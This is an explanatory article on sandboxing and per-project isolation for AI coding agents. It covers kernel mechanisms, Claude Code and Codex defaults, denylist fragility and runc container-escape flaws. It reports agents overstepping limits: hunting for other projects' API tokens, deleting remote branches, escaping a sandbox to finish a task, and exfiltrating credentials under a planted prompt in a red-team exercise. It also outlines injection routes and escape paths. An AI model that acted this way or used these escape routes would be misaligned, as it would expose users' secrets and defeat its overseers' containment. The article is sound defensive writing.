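# Sandboxing and Per-Project Isolation for AI Agents That Run Code

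## What an agent can reach when it runs code under a user's account

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change or contact. Engineers have long used sandboxes for code they did not write or do not trust, such as the scripts in web pages, and now also use them for AI coding agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. A coding agent's tools include a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. The agent writes software and runs it, often with little or no human review. Per-project isolation gives each project its own sandbox, so that a failure in one project does not affect the others.

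How useful a sandbox is depends on what the agent could do without one. On an ordinary developer's machine, an unsandboxed agent could do nearly everything the developer could.

### From model output to running command

OpenAI explains in its account of its shell tool that a language model on its own can only propose a command, and a separate program, the orchestrator, has to run it. The orchestrator sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to run the project's tests. The orchestrator runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it is done and returns a message for the user, according to InfoQ's (2026) summary of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

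One request can trigger many commands. OpenAI notes in its description of the agent loop that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Each command depends on what the prompt contains at that moment, including files, error messages and web pages the agent has read, so nobody can list the commands in advance.

A designer can't take code execution away, because an agent that fixes a failing test has to run the test to find out whether the fix worked. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* states that these tools execute arbitrary code by design. The guidance was written by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks NVIDIA's own systems to find weaknesses.

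### Ambient authority

When a developer starts the orchestrator, the operating system runs it under the developer's account. Every process the orchestrator starts, directly or through another process, inherits that account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every program's requests for files, memory and network access. When one of these processes tries to open a file, the kernel compares the file's permissions with the account, without checking who wrote the command or for what task.

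Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for the permissions a program has because of the account it runs under, whether or not its task needs them. A text editor has it too, and could in principle delete every photograph on the disk. People tolerate this because a text editor does roughly the same few things every day. An agent's next command is much harder to predict, and NVIDIA points out that it runs with the same permissions and entitlements as the user.

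A developer has ten projects on one laptop. The home folder holds an SSH key, a file used to prove the developer's identity to remote servers, which gives access to the online repositories of all ten projects. A second file holds credentials for the company's cloud account. Each project folder also contains an API token, a secret string that gives a program access to that project's live production system. The developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in the first project. The agent needs only that project's folder, and perhaps no secrets. A single harmful command could do the following:

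| Action | On the laptop | Beyond the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Source code of ten projects, the SSH key, the cloud credentials, ten production tokens | Private data in every service those secrets open |
| Change | Code in nine unrelated projects, shell start-up files, Git settings | Code in ten online repositories, settings of live systems |
| Delete | Work in any project that the developer has not yet saved elsewhere | Branches, databases, cloud storage |
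| Send | Any of these files, to any server the laptop can contact | The recipient can use the secrets until someone revokes them |

Protections outside the laptop limit some of these entries. A repository host may block anyone from overwriting the main branch, and a cloud administrator may have given the developer read-only access. However, nothing on the laptop separates the ten projects. The developer issued a separate token for each one, but stored all ten where one account can read them.

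Some of the damage would also outlast the agent's session. NVIDIA gives the example of a command planted in the shell's start-up file, which runs automatically after the agent has stopped. A changed Git setting can likewise redirect sensitive data to an attacker's server while the developer works as usual.

### Blast radius and the probability of failure

An environment's blast radius is everything that could be read, changed or destroyed if code running in it turns harmful. It is separate from the chance that something goes wrong. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, likewise divides a deployment's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do.

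In the simplest case, expected damage is *p* × *d*, where *p* is the probability of a failure and *d* is the average damage when one happens. The blast radius is the upper limit on *d*. Most mistakes do much less damage than that. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong folder usually leaves the user's other folders intact.

Small probabilities add up over long runs. If each command independently has probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful command in *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful. The risk is then about 2% for a task of 200 commands and about 63% for 10,000 commands. A model ten times more reliable would reduce the second figure to about 10%. Now suppose the developer has ten projects, and an unconfined agent's harmful command would damage all of them equally. Keeping the original model but confining each agent to one project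 would leave the risk at 63%, but each harmful command would damage only one project. Either change reduces expected damage tenfold, but without confinement, even the more reliable model could still destroy all ten projects at once, which may be the only outcome that matters to a small company.

An attacker who chooses the command will go for the most valuable thing within reach, which pushes *d* towards its maximum. The attacker can also try repeatedly, which raises the chance of success. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

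According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, but the theoretical blast radius grows as people give more capable agents more access. The company writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, yet that level of access is now routine there. A lower likelihood of failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lower total risk.

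### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the sources of harm into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. In the simplest case of misuse, a careless user tells the agent to run a destructive command they do not understand. Malicious users are harder to contain. In the laptop example, the owner already has every permission the agent has and can switch the sandbox off. Containment constrains malicious users mainly where somebody else, such as an employer or a hosting service, controls the boundary.

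Agents also do damage that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local ones. Another agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. On the ten-project laptop, that search would find tokens for the nine other projects, and the agent could continue its task with a production token from one of them. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager and distinguishes it from honest mistakes, in which the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. It also lists a model pursuing its own goal, which the company said it was not seeing in practice at the time.

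It is uncertain how often agents act outside their assigned task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. This figure is the top of a range and counts harmless actions, so it is better evidence of how loosely agents keep to a task than of how often they cause damage.

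Outside attackers have two main routes in, prompt injection and poisoned software packages. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. According to NVIDIA, these instructions can sit in places such as repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), histories of past changes, the rules files that tell an agent how to behave in a project, and responses from connected tools. A poisoned package is a more conventional attack and does not require fooling the model. The agent installs the package for a legitimate reason, and the package's code runs with the user's authority.

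Models have become better at resisting planted instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside firm made 720 injection attempts against the company's newer models, with an automated check on the models' actions switched on, and none succeeded. However, the firm had tuned the attacks against an older model, so the result is weak evidence of how the newer models would handle an attacker who adapts to them. The result also does not cover poisoned packages.

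In a February 2026 exercise described by Anthropic, a researcher on an internal red team sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt. Among ordinary-looking set-up steps, the prompt told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credential file and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The case fits more than one category, since an attacker, a careless user or an over-obedient agent could fairly be blamed. The model's defences are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction.

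Either a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach or a network rule that blocked the outside server would have stopped all 24. Both controls work regardless of who or what initiated the command. Rashidi similarly argues that even a perfectly aligned model can execute a dangerous action if nothing limits what it can do, and that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the system blocks the action.

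The cause does affect how strong the boundary has to be. A confused agent would probably stop when blocked, while an attacker would probably look for a way through. The distinction isn't clear-cut, though, because Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

### Why approval prompts do not suffice

One alternative is for the agent to show the user each command and wait for approval. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network.

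Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. It is more telling that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, since they were evidently willing to refuse things but seldom refused individual commands.

Anthropic also describes a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. There are reasons to discount the exact numbers, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic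 published the result in a post announcing the product feature that replaces human approval. Still, the decline is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts, and NVIDIA warns of the same habituation, usually called approval fatigue.

Reading each approval prompt carefully would not fully solve the problem, because the prompt shows the command but not everything it will do. A developer who approves "run the tests" approves whatever the test files contain, including code the agent just wrote. NVIDIA raises this as a general objection to tool-call checks, because the application that asked for approval cannot see or stop what a subprocess does once it has control.

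Many people stop using permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, cited by Rashidi, users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and work that stalls on constant approvals.

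A second model can approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic says its automated approver catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. That figure comes from the earlier post, which reported that the approver missed 17% of 52 real cases, or about nine actions. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", it treated that as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In the 1,053-tester study, the approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, though those were written to be clearly dangerous. The approver is a large improvement on a user who clicks through prompts inattentively, but it will eventually miss a harmful action if an agent issues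 hundreds of commands.

Defenders of human oversight can reasonably reply that skilled users do not supervise by reading every prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions to study how people work with agents as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report of the figures, new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, while interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong. The company also concedes that switching to the automated approver is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

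This reply seems right about a large class of failures. An expert who sees an agent redesigning the wrong module can stop it and lose only ten minutes. But the figures do not show how many interruptions came in time, and some harms happen too fast to interrupt, such as reading a key and sending it away, which takes about a second. Anthropic adds that the method needs users who are technical and attentive enough to notice drift, and that it is much less likely to work when one person runs several agents at once. Human judgement is therefore best used on plans and direction, where people demonstrably do push back, and something else has to cover the fast and irreversible actions.

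### Confinement and least privilege

Lampson (1973) described the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs someone else's program and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the customer's data to the program's owner. A cautious customer, he wrote, grants access only to the items that the program needs as input or output. He also explained that leaks are worse than wrong answers because errors leave evidence in the program's output, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

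Lampson described confinement as a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not as a property of the program. The customer therefore does not have to establish whether the program is honest, and for the same reason a sandbox can treat a confused agent and a hijacked one alike. Lampson considered total isolation, in which the program may call no other program, impractical even though it would prevent leaks. Anything looser leaves channels that someone has to find and close. His examples of such channels ranged from files that the program's owner could later collect to information encoded in the bill for the service.

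Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The same paper contains the standard statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (original pages reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). The main reason they gave was that this limits the damage from "an accident or error", which applies even without an attacker. They also recommended that a system refuse access by default and list what it permits, because anything left off the list by mistake then stays inaccessible.

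Lampson's customer borrowed a finished program from a known owner. A coding agent is a harder case because it writes its program as it goes, partly from text written by strangers, so the developer can't inspect the whole program beforehand. Least privilege still determines what the agent should have access to on the laptop. An agent fixing a test in the first project should be able to change that project's folder and read the tools it needs to run the test. It doesn't need the other nine folders, the shared SSH key or the cloud credentials. The developer's account can't enforce that limit because it grants the same permissions to every program the developer starts, but the operating system can attach a narrower set of permissions to the agent's processes and to everything they start.

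## Sandboxes and containers that share the host's kernel

Local sandboxes and containers both rely on the operating system to restrict a process's permissions. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network. It shares the kernel of its host, the machine and operating system it runs on. Local sandboxes and containers don't boot a second operating system, so they start quickly and use little extra memory.

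### One command on its way to the kernel

Suppose the laptop with ten projects runs Linux, and the agent wants to run the first project's tests. The orchestrator first checks the command's text against the user's permission rules to decide whether to run it, refuse it or ask the user. If the command may run, the orchestrator turns the user's settings into a sandbox policy. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* that in Codex, a general setting such as "read only" or "workspace write" selects a policy, which separate code for each operating system translates into restrictions the system can enforce. The workspace is the project folder that the agent may change.

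The orchestrator starts the tests through a launcher, which on Linux is usually bubblewrap, a small program that runs without administrator rights. Bubblewrap sets up the restrictions before it starts the test program, so the tests never run unrestricted. Every process that the tests start inherits the restrictions and can't remove them. If the test runner starts a compiler, and the compiler starts a script that the agent wrote, the script has the same limits as the test runner.

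Now suppose one of the tests tries to write to a file in the second project. To open the file, the test program has to make a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. Several checks then apply:

1. A seccomp filter, if the launcher attached one, decides whether the process may make this kind of system call at all.
2. The kernel looks up the file's path in the process's own table of mounted file systems. The second project may be missing from that table, or read-only in it.
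3. The kernel compares the file's permissions with the account. The developer owns both projects, so this check passes.
4. Landlock rules, if the process has any, can still refuse access.

A refusal at any step ends the attempt, and the test program receives an error. Without a sandbox, the write would only have to pass the account check, and it would succeed.

### What each mechanism restricts

Namespaces control what a process can see. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (Shayon, 2026) lists eight types, each for a different kind of system resource. A mount namespace gives the process its own table of mounted file systems, so a launcher can leave a folder out or include it as read-only. A network namespace gives the process its own network interfaces, and the process stays offline unless the launcher connects one of them to the outside. A process-ID namespace hides the host's other processes,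 so the tests can't inspect or stop the developer's editor.

Creating most of these namespaces normally requires administrator (root) rights. User namespaces get around this by letting a process be root inside the namespace while it remains an ordinary user everywhere else. This lets bubblewrap rearrange the file system for a command without asking for a password.

Linux also divides root's powers into several dozen separate permissions called capabilities. One covers mounting file systems, for example, and another covers loading new code into the kernel. A launcher can drop the capabilities a program doesn't need, so a program running as root inside a container usually has far less power than root on the host.

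Seccomp restricts which system calls a process may make. The launcher attaches a small filter program, and the kernel runs it at every system call. Shayon reports that Linux has roughly 340 system calls and that Docker, a widely used container system, blocks around 40 to 50 of them by default. The filter can read the system call's number and its plain numeric arguments. When a program opens a file, however, it passes the path as a memory address, and the filter can't read the memory at that address. A seccomp filter can therefore stop a program from opening any files, but it can't allow access to one project's files while blocking access to another's.

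A seccomp filter can enforce some useful rules by checking only numeric arguments. On Linux, Claude Code can use one to block Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Some local services accept powerful commands over these sockets, and access to Docker's socket amounts to access to the host, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The filter is an optional component, so a Claude Code sandbox on Linux can run without blocking Unix sockets.

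Landlock restricts access by path and needs no administrator rights. A process declares which folders it will use and how, and the kernel then refuses everything else that the rules cover. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a third-party description of Codex's code, dates the feature to Linux 5.13. Landlock leaves the second project's path in place but blocks writes to it, whereas a mount namespace can hide the project. Landlock rules can only grant access, so it is awkward to make a folder writable while keeping one subfolder read-only.

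Cgroups, short for control groups, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a set of processes can use, and how many processes it can contain. A broken test that keeps starting copies of itself would hit the process limit instead of freezing the laptop. Shayon classes cgroups as protection against denial of service, not against escape. They also wouldn't protect a secret, because reading a key file takes almost no memory or processor time.

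macOS has a different system, Seatbelt, which checks a process's operations against a written profile. Codex starts each command through a system tool called `sandbox-exec`, with a profile that matches the user's chosen mode, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out. Seatbelt applies the profile when a process attempts an operation, so a rule can cover files that do not exist yet. On Linux, bubblewrap needs actual paths when it builds the mount table.

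This difference affects what the same policy protects. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime blocks writes to certain sensitive files in a project. On macOS, but not on Linux, the block also covers repositories that the agent creates during the session. Codex lets a user write one rule that hides every file whose name ends in `.env`, a common place for secrets. On Linux, though, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to set how many folder levels it searches.

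### How bubblewrap and Docker combine them

Coding agents generally use bubblewrap to build a restricted view of the host's files. Bubblewrap mounts the disk as read-only, mounts the workspace over it as writable, and runs the command in new namespaces. The agent software can add a seccomp filter. The command can use the developer's compilers and libraries in their usual places. It can also read most of the developer's other files, because a read-only mount only blocks writes.

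Docker instead starts from an image, a packaged file system that holds programs and libraries but none of the developer's files. The user then mounts the project folder into the container. The other nine projects and the SSH key are absent unless the user mounts them too. Docker also applies its default seccomp filter and a shortened list of capabilities. It can limit memory and processor time through cgroups, but only does so if the user sets a limit.

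A command in a typical container can read much less of the developer's data than a command in a typical bubblewrap sandbox, although both rely on the same kernel features. The container takes more work to set up, because its image has to contain every tool the project needs. Isolation in both depends on the shared kernel having no flaw that the command can exploit.

Running a bubblewrap sandbox inside a container can make the setup less secure. In an ordinary container, bubblewrap can't mount a fresh view of process information. Claude Code has a weaker nested mode for this case, which Anthropic recommends only when the outer container already provides enough isolation. Shayon describes developers who get around the problem by running the container in Docker's privileged mode. That mode grants all capabilities and removes the seccomp filter and the limits on device access, so the container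 loses several of its own protections to make room for the inner sandbox. When a container blocks the Codex sandbox, OpenAI advises making the container itself strict enough and turning off the inner sandbox.

### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex now use nearly the same kernel features. In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex's Linux sandbox as using Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. OpenAI moved the sandbox to bubblewrap in version 0.115 and kept Landlock as a fallback. One plausible reason for the change is that Codex makes the workspace writable but keeps its version-control data read-only, a combination that Landlock handles badly.

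The two products differ more in what they switch on and what they cover. Besides shell commands, a coding agent usually has built-in tools for reading and editing files. Users can add hooks, which are commands the agent software runs automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. They can also connect tool servers, which are separate programs that give the agent more abilities, such as querying a database. Most tool servers use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

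| | Claude Code's shell sandbox | Codex with default permissions |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| What a command can read | Almost the whole computer | The workspace and most other files |
| What a command can write | The working folder and its subfolders | The workspace and temporary folders, except version-control data and Codex settings |
| Network | No destination until the user approves it | Off |
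| Built-in file tools | Outside the sandbox, under permission rules | Inside the sandbox |
| Hooks | Outside the sandbox | The user has to review and trust them first |
| Tool servers | Outside the sandbox | Under separate controls |

The Codex column describes its "workspace write" mode, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* calls the default for local work. However, Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, and it may start in read-only mode until the user marks a folder as trusted. Codex also has a sandbox for native Windows, whereas Claude Code's shell sandbox needs the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

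On the ten-project laptop, both sets of defaults would stop the tests in the first project from changing the other nine projects, but not from reading them or the SSH key. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* presents the broad read access in Codex as a deliberate balance between access and constraint. An agent needs to read compilers and libraries outside the project, and a vendor can't know in advance where each developer keeps them. Both products let users narrow this read access. In Claude Code, two settings block the home folder and reopen the current project. In Codex, a custom profile can deny access to the whole disk except the workspace and a minimal set of system folders.

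Other tools also commonly combine broad read access with narrow write access. Shayon reports that the coding editor Cursor lets its agent read widely but write only to the open workspace and temporary files, and that Google's Gemini CLI, like Claude Code, had its sandbox off by default in February 2026. Shayon defends such designs by arguing that the agent on a laptop is mostly helpful and occasionally careless, so the sandbox only has to catch common mistakes. That assumption fits an overeager agent better than a hijacked one, which could seek out the files that the defaults leave readable.

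Coverage matters because the model chooses which tool to use. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the kernel blocks shell commands that write to the second project. If the model makes the same change with the built-in editing tool, only the permission rules can block it, and those rules are part of the agent software. A tool server with access to a production database also runs under the developer's full account. Anthropic therefore advises against relying on the shell sandbox alone for unattended work and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. The runtime, still a research preview, applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to every part of the session.

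Codex leaves tool servers outside its command sandbox as well. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists them, along with browser use and app connectors, among the features that have their own controls. One is an approval prompt for destructive actions, which always appears if the tool is labeled as destructive, but a careless or dishonest developer could leave that label out. OpenAI also requires users to review and trust each hook before it runs, unless an administrator manages the hook. This review doesn't limit what a hook can reach once it runs.

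### When the sandbox cannot start

A user can turn on sandboxing and still have no sandbox if bubblewrap is missing or the operating system doesn't support what it needs. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces by default, which prevents bubblewrap from working until someone changes a setting.

According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. The July version also describes running commands unsandboxed as the default. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit at start-up instead, and Anthropic suggests it for organisations that require sandboxing.

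This default lets developers on unsupported machines keep working, and Anthropic says that commands that can't be sandboxed still go through the ordinary permission rules. However, someone who has also bypassed permission prompts would have neither protection and might not notice, because a start-up warning is easy to miss in an unattended session. Anthropic's sandbox runtime has a safer default. It blocks the network and nearly all writes if there is no settings file, and it refuses to start if the file is invalid.

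OpenAI is stricter with Codex. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux, it looks for an installed copy of bubblewrap, then tries a bundled helper, and warns the user at start-up if either bubblewrap or the necessary user namespaces are missing. It may fall back on Landlock, but it rejects policies that Landlock can't express. According to OpenOxide, on kernels older than 5.13, the Landlock restrictions in the fallback code silently weaken and the agent runs anyway. OpenOxide labels that code as legacy, so this probably affects few current installations.

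Repairing a failed sandbox can also make the rest of the machine less secure. Ubuntu restricts user namespaces because they give ordinary programs access to kernel code that only root could otherwise reach. Anthropic's instructions exempt only bubblewrap from the restriction. OpenAI's instructions include a command that lifts it for every program on the computer, which also fixes the sandbox but lets all of those programs reach that kernel code.

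### When the sandbox blocks a command

Even a working sandbox blocks some legitimate commands. For example, Docker commands do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does a file-watching program that some test tools use. If a restriction caused the failure, Claude can read the error message and try the same command again without the sandbox, by setting a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. The ordinary permission rules apply to this retry, so the user has to approve it.

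The July 2026 documentation still describes this retry as normal behaviour and shows how to start a session without it. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes the option. An organisation that wants to enforce the sandbox must therefore at least turn it on, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and forbid retries outside it. Even then, developers can add programs to a list of commands that always run unsandboxed, and administrators have no setting to prevent that.

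The retry depends on the kind of approval that users tend to give without much thought. The prompt also appears when a task has stalled and approval seems to be the quickest way to finish it. But it appears less often than ordinary prompts did, so users may pay it more attention. No published study seems to have measured either effect.

Codex also asks before a command leaves its sandbox, unless the user has turned off prompts, in which case it has to work within the sandbox's limits. Users can have a second model review these requests instead, and if the review breaks down, the action does not run. They can also write rules that let commands that start with certain text run outside the sandbox. OpenAI lets its own staff use only the read-only and workspace-write modes, not full access, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

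### The 84% fall in permission prompts

Anthropic introduced the sandbox largely to reduce approval fatigue. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

The figure measures convenience. Claude Code's sandbox can run sandboxed commands automatically or ask about each one, and both modes impose the same limits on files and network. Switching to the automatic mode could therefore remove most of a user's prompts without changing what a harmful command can reach. Looser limits would reduce prompts further, because fewer commands would need an exception.

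Fewer prompts could still improve security indirectly if users read the remaining ones more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't show whether they do. To show that, Anthropic would have to report how often users refused dangerous commands with and without the sandbox, or how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

### Kernel rules and lists of forbidden commands

Many users try to limit agents with a denylist, a list of command patterns that the agent must never run. The agent software checks each proposed command against the list before running it. A denylist needs no kernel support and takes a minute to write, but it matches the text of a command, not its effects. Other commands can do most of what a blocked command can do to a file.

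Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often denylists miss these alternatives. They collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public GitHub repositories. Of the denylists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for the open-source agent OpenCode and 136 for Codex. Their tool, ShellSieve, prompts a language model for commands that might perform one of seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting or copying a file, or changing its permissions or owner. ShellSieve then runs each command in a sandbox with specially marked files and keeps it only if the operation took place, so commands that don't work aren't counted as gaps in a denylist.

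Chen and Lin call a list fragile if it blocks at least one command that performs an operation but misses another command that does the same. For each of the seven operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it were fragile. When Chen and Lin grouped the projects by popularity, the rate stayed above 44% in every group, although the most popular group had only 11 lists. They also found a gap in the list of code-running commands that Anthropic builds into Claude Code's auto mode, and reported it to the company.

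Lengthening the lists would be of limited help. The average list would need 217 more commands to block file reading completely, and a new program on the machine could add to that number. Less widely installed commands were more likely to be missing, which suggests that list authors did not know about them. Commands with several uses also caused more gaps, probably because list authors left them out so that developers could keep using them. Few of the gaps came from obscure features. Of the commands whose short public help page mentions an operation, 40.1% were gaps, compared with 5.7% of the rest. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could presumably examine a single list very cheaply.

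The study could understate or overstate the problem. ShellSieve finds only the alternatives that its model generates, so the true rates could be higher. But Chen and Lin assumed, without asking the people who wrote the lists, that anyone who blocks one way of deleting a file intends to block every way. Some may only have wanted to catch an agent that uses the usual command by mistake, and an incomplete list has some value for that purpose. It has less value if the agent responds to a refusal by trying something else, as overeager agents do, and little if an attacker who knows the list chooses the command.

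A kernel rule applies whichever command the agent chooses. If the sandbox denies access to a file, all of the 200 or more commands that could otherwise read it fail at the same point, and so does a program the agent writes to read it.

Rules about command text can still block some operations that the kernel can't distinguish from ordinary ones. An ordinary upload to a remote repository and one that overwrites a branch's history both reach the kernel as encrypted data for the same server, so distinguishing them requires the text of the command or a check on the server. A denylist will stop an agent that overwrites the branch with the usual command, but the repository host has to protect the branch to rule out overwrites entirely.

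## Container escape

A container escape happens when code inside a container bypasses the container's isolation and gains access to the host. If the agent on the ten-project laptop works in a container that holds only the first project, an escape lets a harmful command reach the other nine projects, the SSH key and the cloud credentials again. The command may reach more than it could without a container, because many escapes end with root rights on the host, which the developer's own account normally lacks.

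### What counts as an escape

The kernel still applies a container's restrictions to root inside it, so becoming root there is not an escape. It does help an attacker, because some escapes require root inside the container.

Data can also leave a container without an escape. If the developer puts a production token in the container and lets it contact outside servers, a script can send the token to one of them even if the container has no flaws. Deleting the first project's files from the host's disk isn't an escape either, because the developer mounted that folder as writable.

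Code that crashes the shared kernel stops the host and every other container on it, but gains no access to them. Engineers call this denial of service. Some of the flaws described below allow both a crash and an escape.

An escape can start from a dangerous setting, a flaw in the program that creates containers, or a flaw in the kernel. The fix depends on the cause.

### Dangerous configuration

Sometimes all the software works as intended, but the person who set up the container has given it a permission that amounts to control of the host, usually without meaning to.

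Docker's privileged mode is the broadest of these permissions and lifts most of a container's restrictions. It even gives code in the container access to the host's disks, including the files the container was supposed to hide. Exposing the Docker socket to a container has much the same effect and is easier to overlook. The Docker service normally runs as root on the host and starts containers on request, so code that can reach the socket can request a second container without the first one's restrictions. Developers often expose the socket for a good reason, such as letting a test suite start a database in its own container.

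The danger of a writable host mount depends on which folder is mounted. Mounting the first project's folder exposes only that project, but mounting a folder of system settings exposes the whole host, because some of those files determine which programs the host runs automatically as root.

Narrower mistakes can be just as serious. A container granted only the capability to load code into the kernel can defeat every restriction the kernel enforces. A container that shares the host's process list and is allowed to inspect other processes can read the memory of programs outside it. In Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, an account with permission to create containers may be able to create a privileged one.

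A patch can't fix these mistakes, because the software is working as designed. The developer has to remove the permission, and can check for it by reading the container's settings before starting the container. Replacing what the permission was for is harder. A team whose tests need Docker, for example, has to replace the agent's access to the Docker socket with a separate Docker service that controls nothing else of value.

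### Flaws in the container runtime

A container runtime, such as the runc program used by Docker and many other systems, creates a container from an image and a set of settings. Runc starts with privileges on the host, prepares the container's file system, applies the restrictions and then starts the program inside. It briefly handles files that an attacker may have supplied while it still has those privileges, and a mistake then can give the container access to a host resource.

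The best-known recent example is CVE-2024-21626, also called Leaky Vessels. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a security flaw.) Rashidi, who checked the flaw against the US government's vulnerability database, explains that runc leaked a file descriptor, a handle to an open file or folder. A crafted container could use this handle, which referred to a directory on the host, to reach the host's file system. The mount namespace didn't prevent this because it controls which paths a process can look up, and this process already held a handle to a directory outside the container. The runc developers have since patched the flaw.

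In November 2025, Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three more flaws. Sarai works on containers at SUSE, a Linux company. All three flaws involve `/proc`, a folder of virtual files through which the kernel reports on processes and accepts settings. Some of these settings apply to the whole machine, so runc hides the dangerous files or makes them read-only. An attacker who interfered with the right files while runc was setting up a container could defeat that protection:

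- CVE-2025-31133 is a flaw in how runc hides files.
- CVE-2025-52565 is a similar flaw in how runc sets up the container's console.
- CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker redirect data that runc itself writes.

Each flaw can allow a full container escape or crash the host. The redirection flaw also bypasses AppArmor and SELinux, which many Linux distributions use to restrict programs further. On some hosts, AppArmor or SELinux would block the hiding flaw or the console flaw alone, but not when an attacker combines it with the redirection flaw. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), an overview from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, rates the flaws at 7.3 out of 10. Sarai explains that this score is from runc's point of view, and that the severity for a networked system such as Docker or Kubernetes would probably be much higher.

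The attacks work only if somebody starts a container with custom mount settings, and Sarai writes that people who run no untrusted images are safe from them. An agent inside a container that the developer started with ordinary settings couldn't meet that condition by itself. However, a Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image, can contain such settings, so an agent that writes one could meet the condition as soon as the developer builds the image.

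The redirection flaw is a variant of one from 2019 whose fix was incomplete, according to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025). Sarai adds that the runc developers knew this kind of attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences as future work, but other researchers reported the flaw before the thorough fix was ready. That fix took more than 20 patches and an audit of every place where runc writes data.

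Sarai calls the three flaws "very easy-to-make logic flaws", and two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar ones. LXC, an older container system, appears to have some too, but its developers do not treat them as security issues because they consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure.

To guard against the hiding and console flaws, Sarai also recommends using user namespaces and running the container's programs without root. For the redirection flaw, he recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself runs without root privileges. These measures would have blocked most of the attacks before any patch existed. On the laptop, though, they would protect the operating system better than the developer's data. If code escapes from a rootless container through some other flaw, it runs under the developer's account and can read all ten projects and the SSH key.

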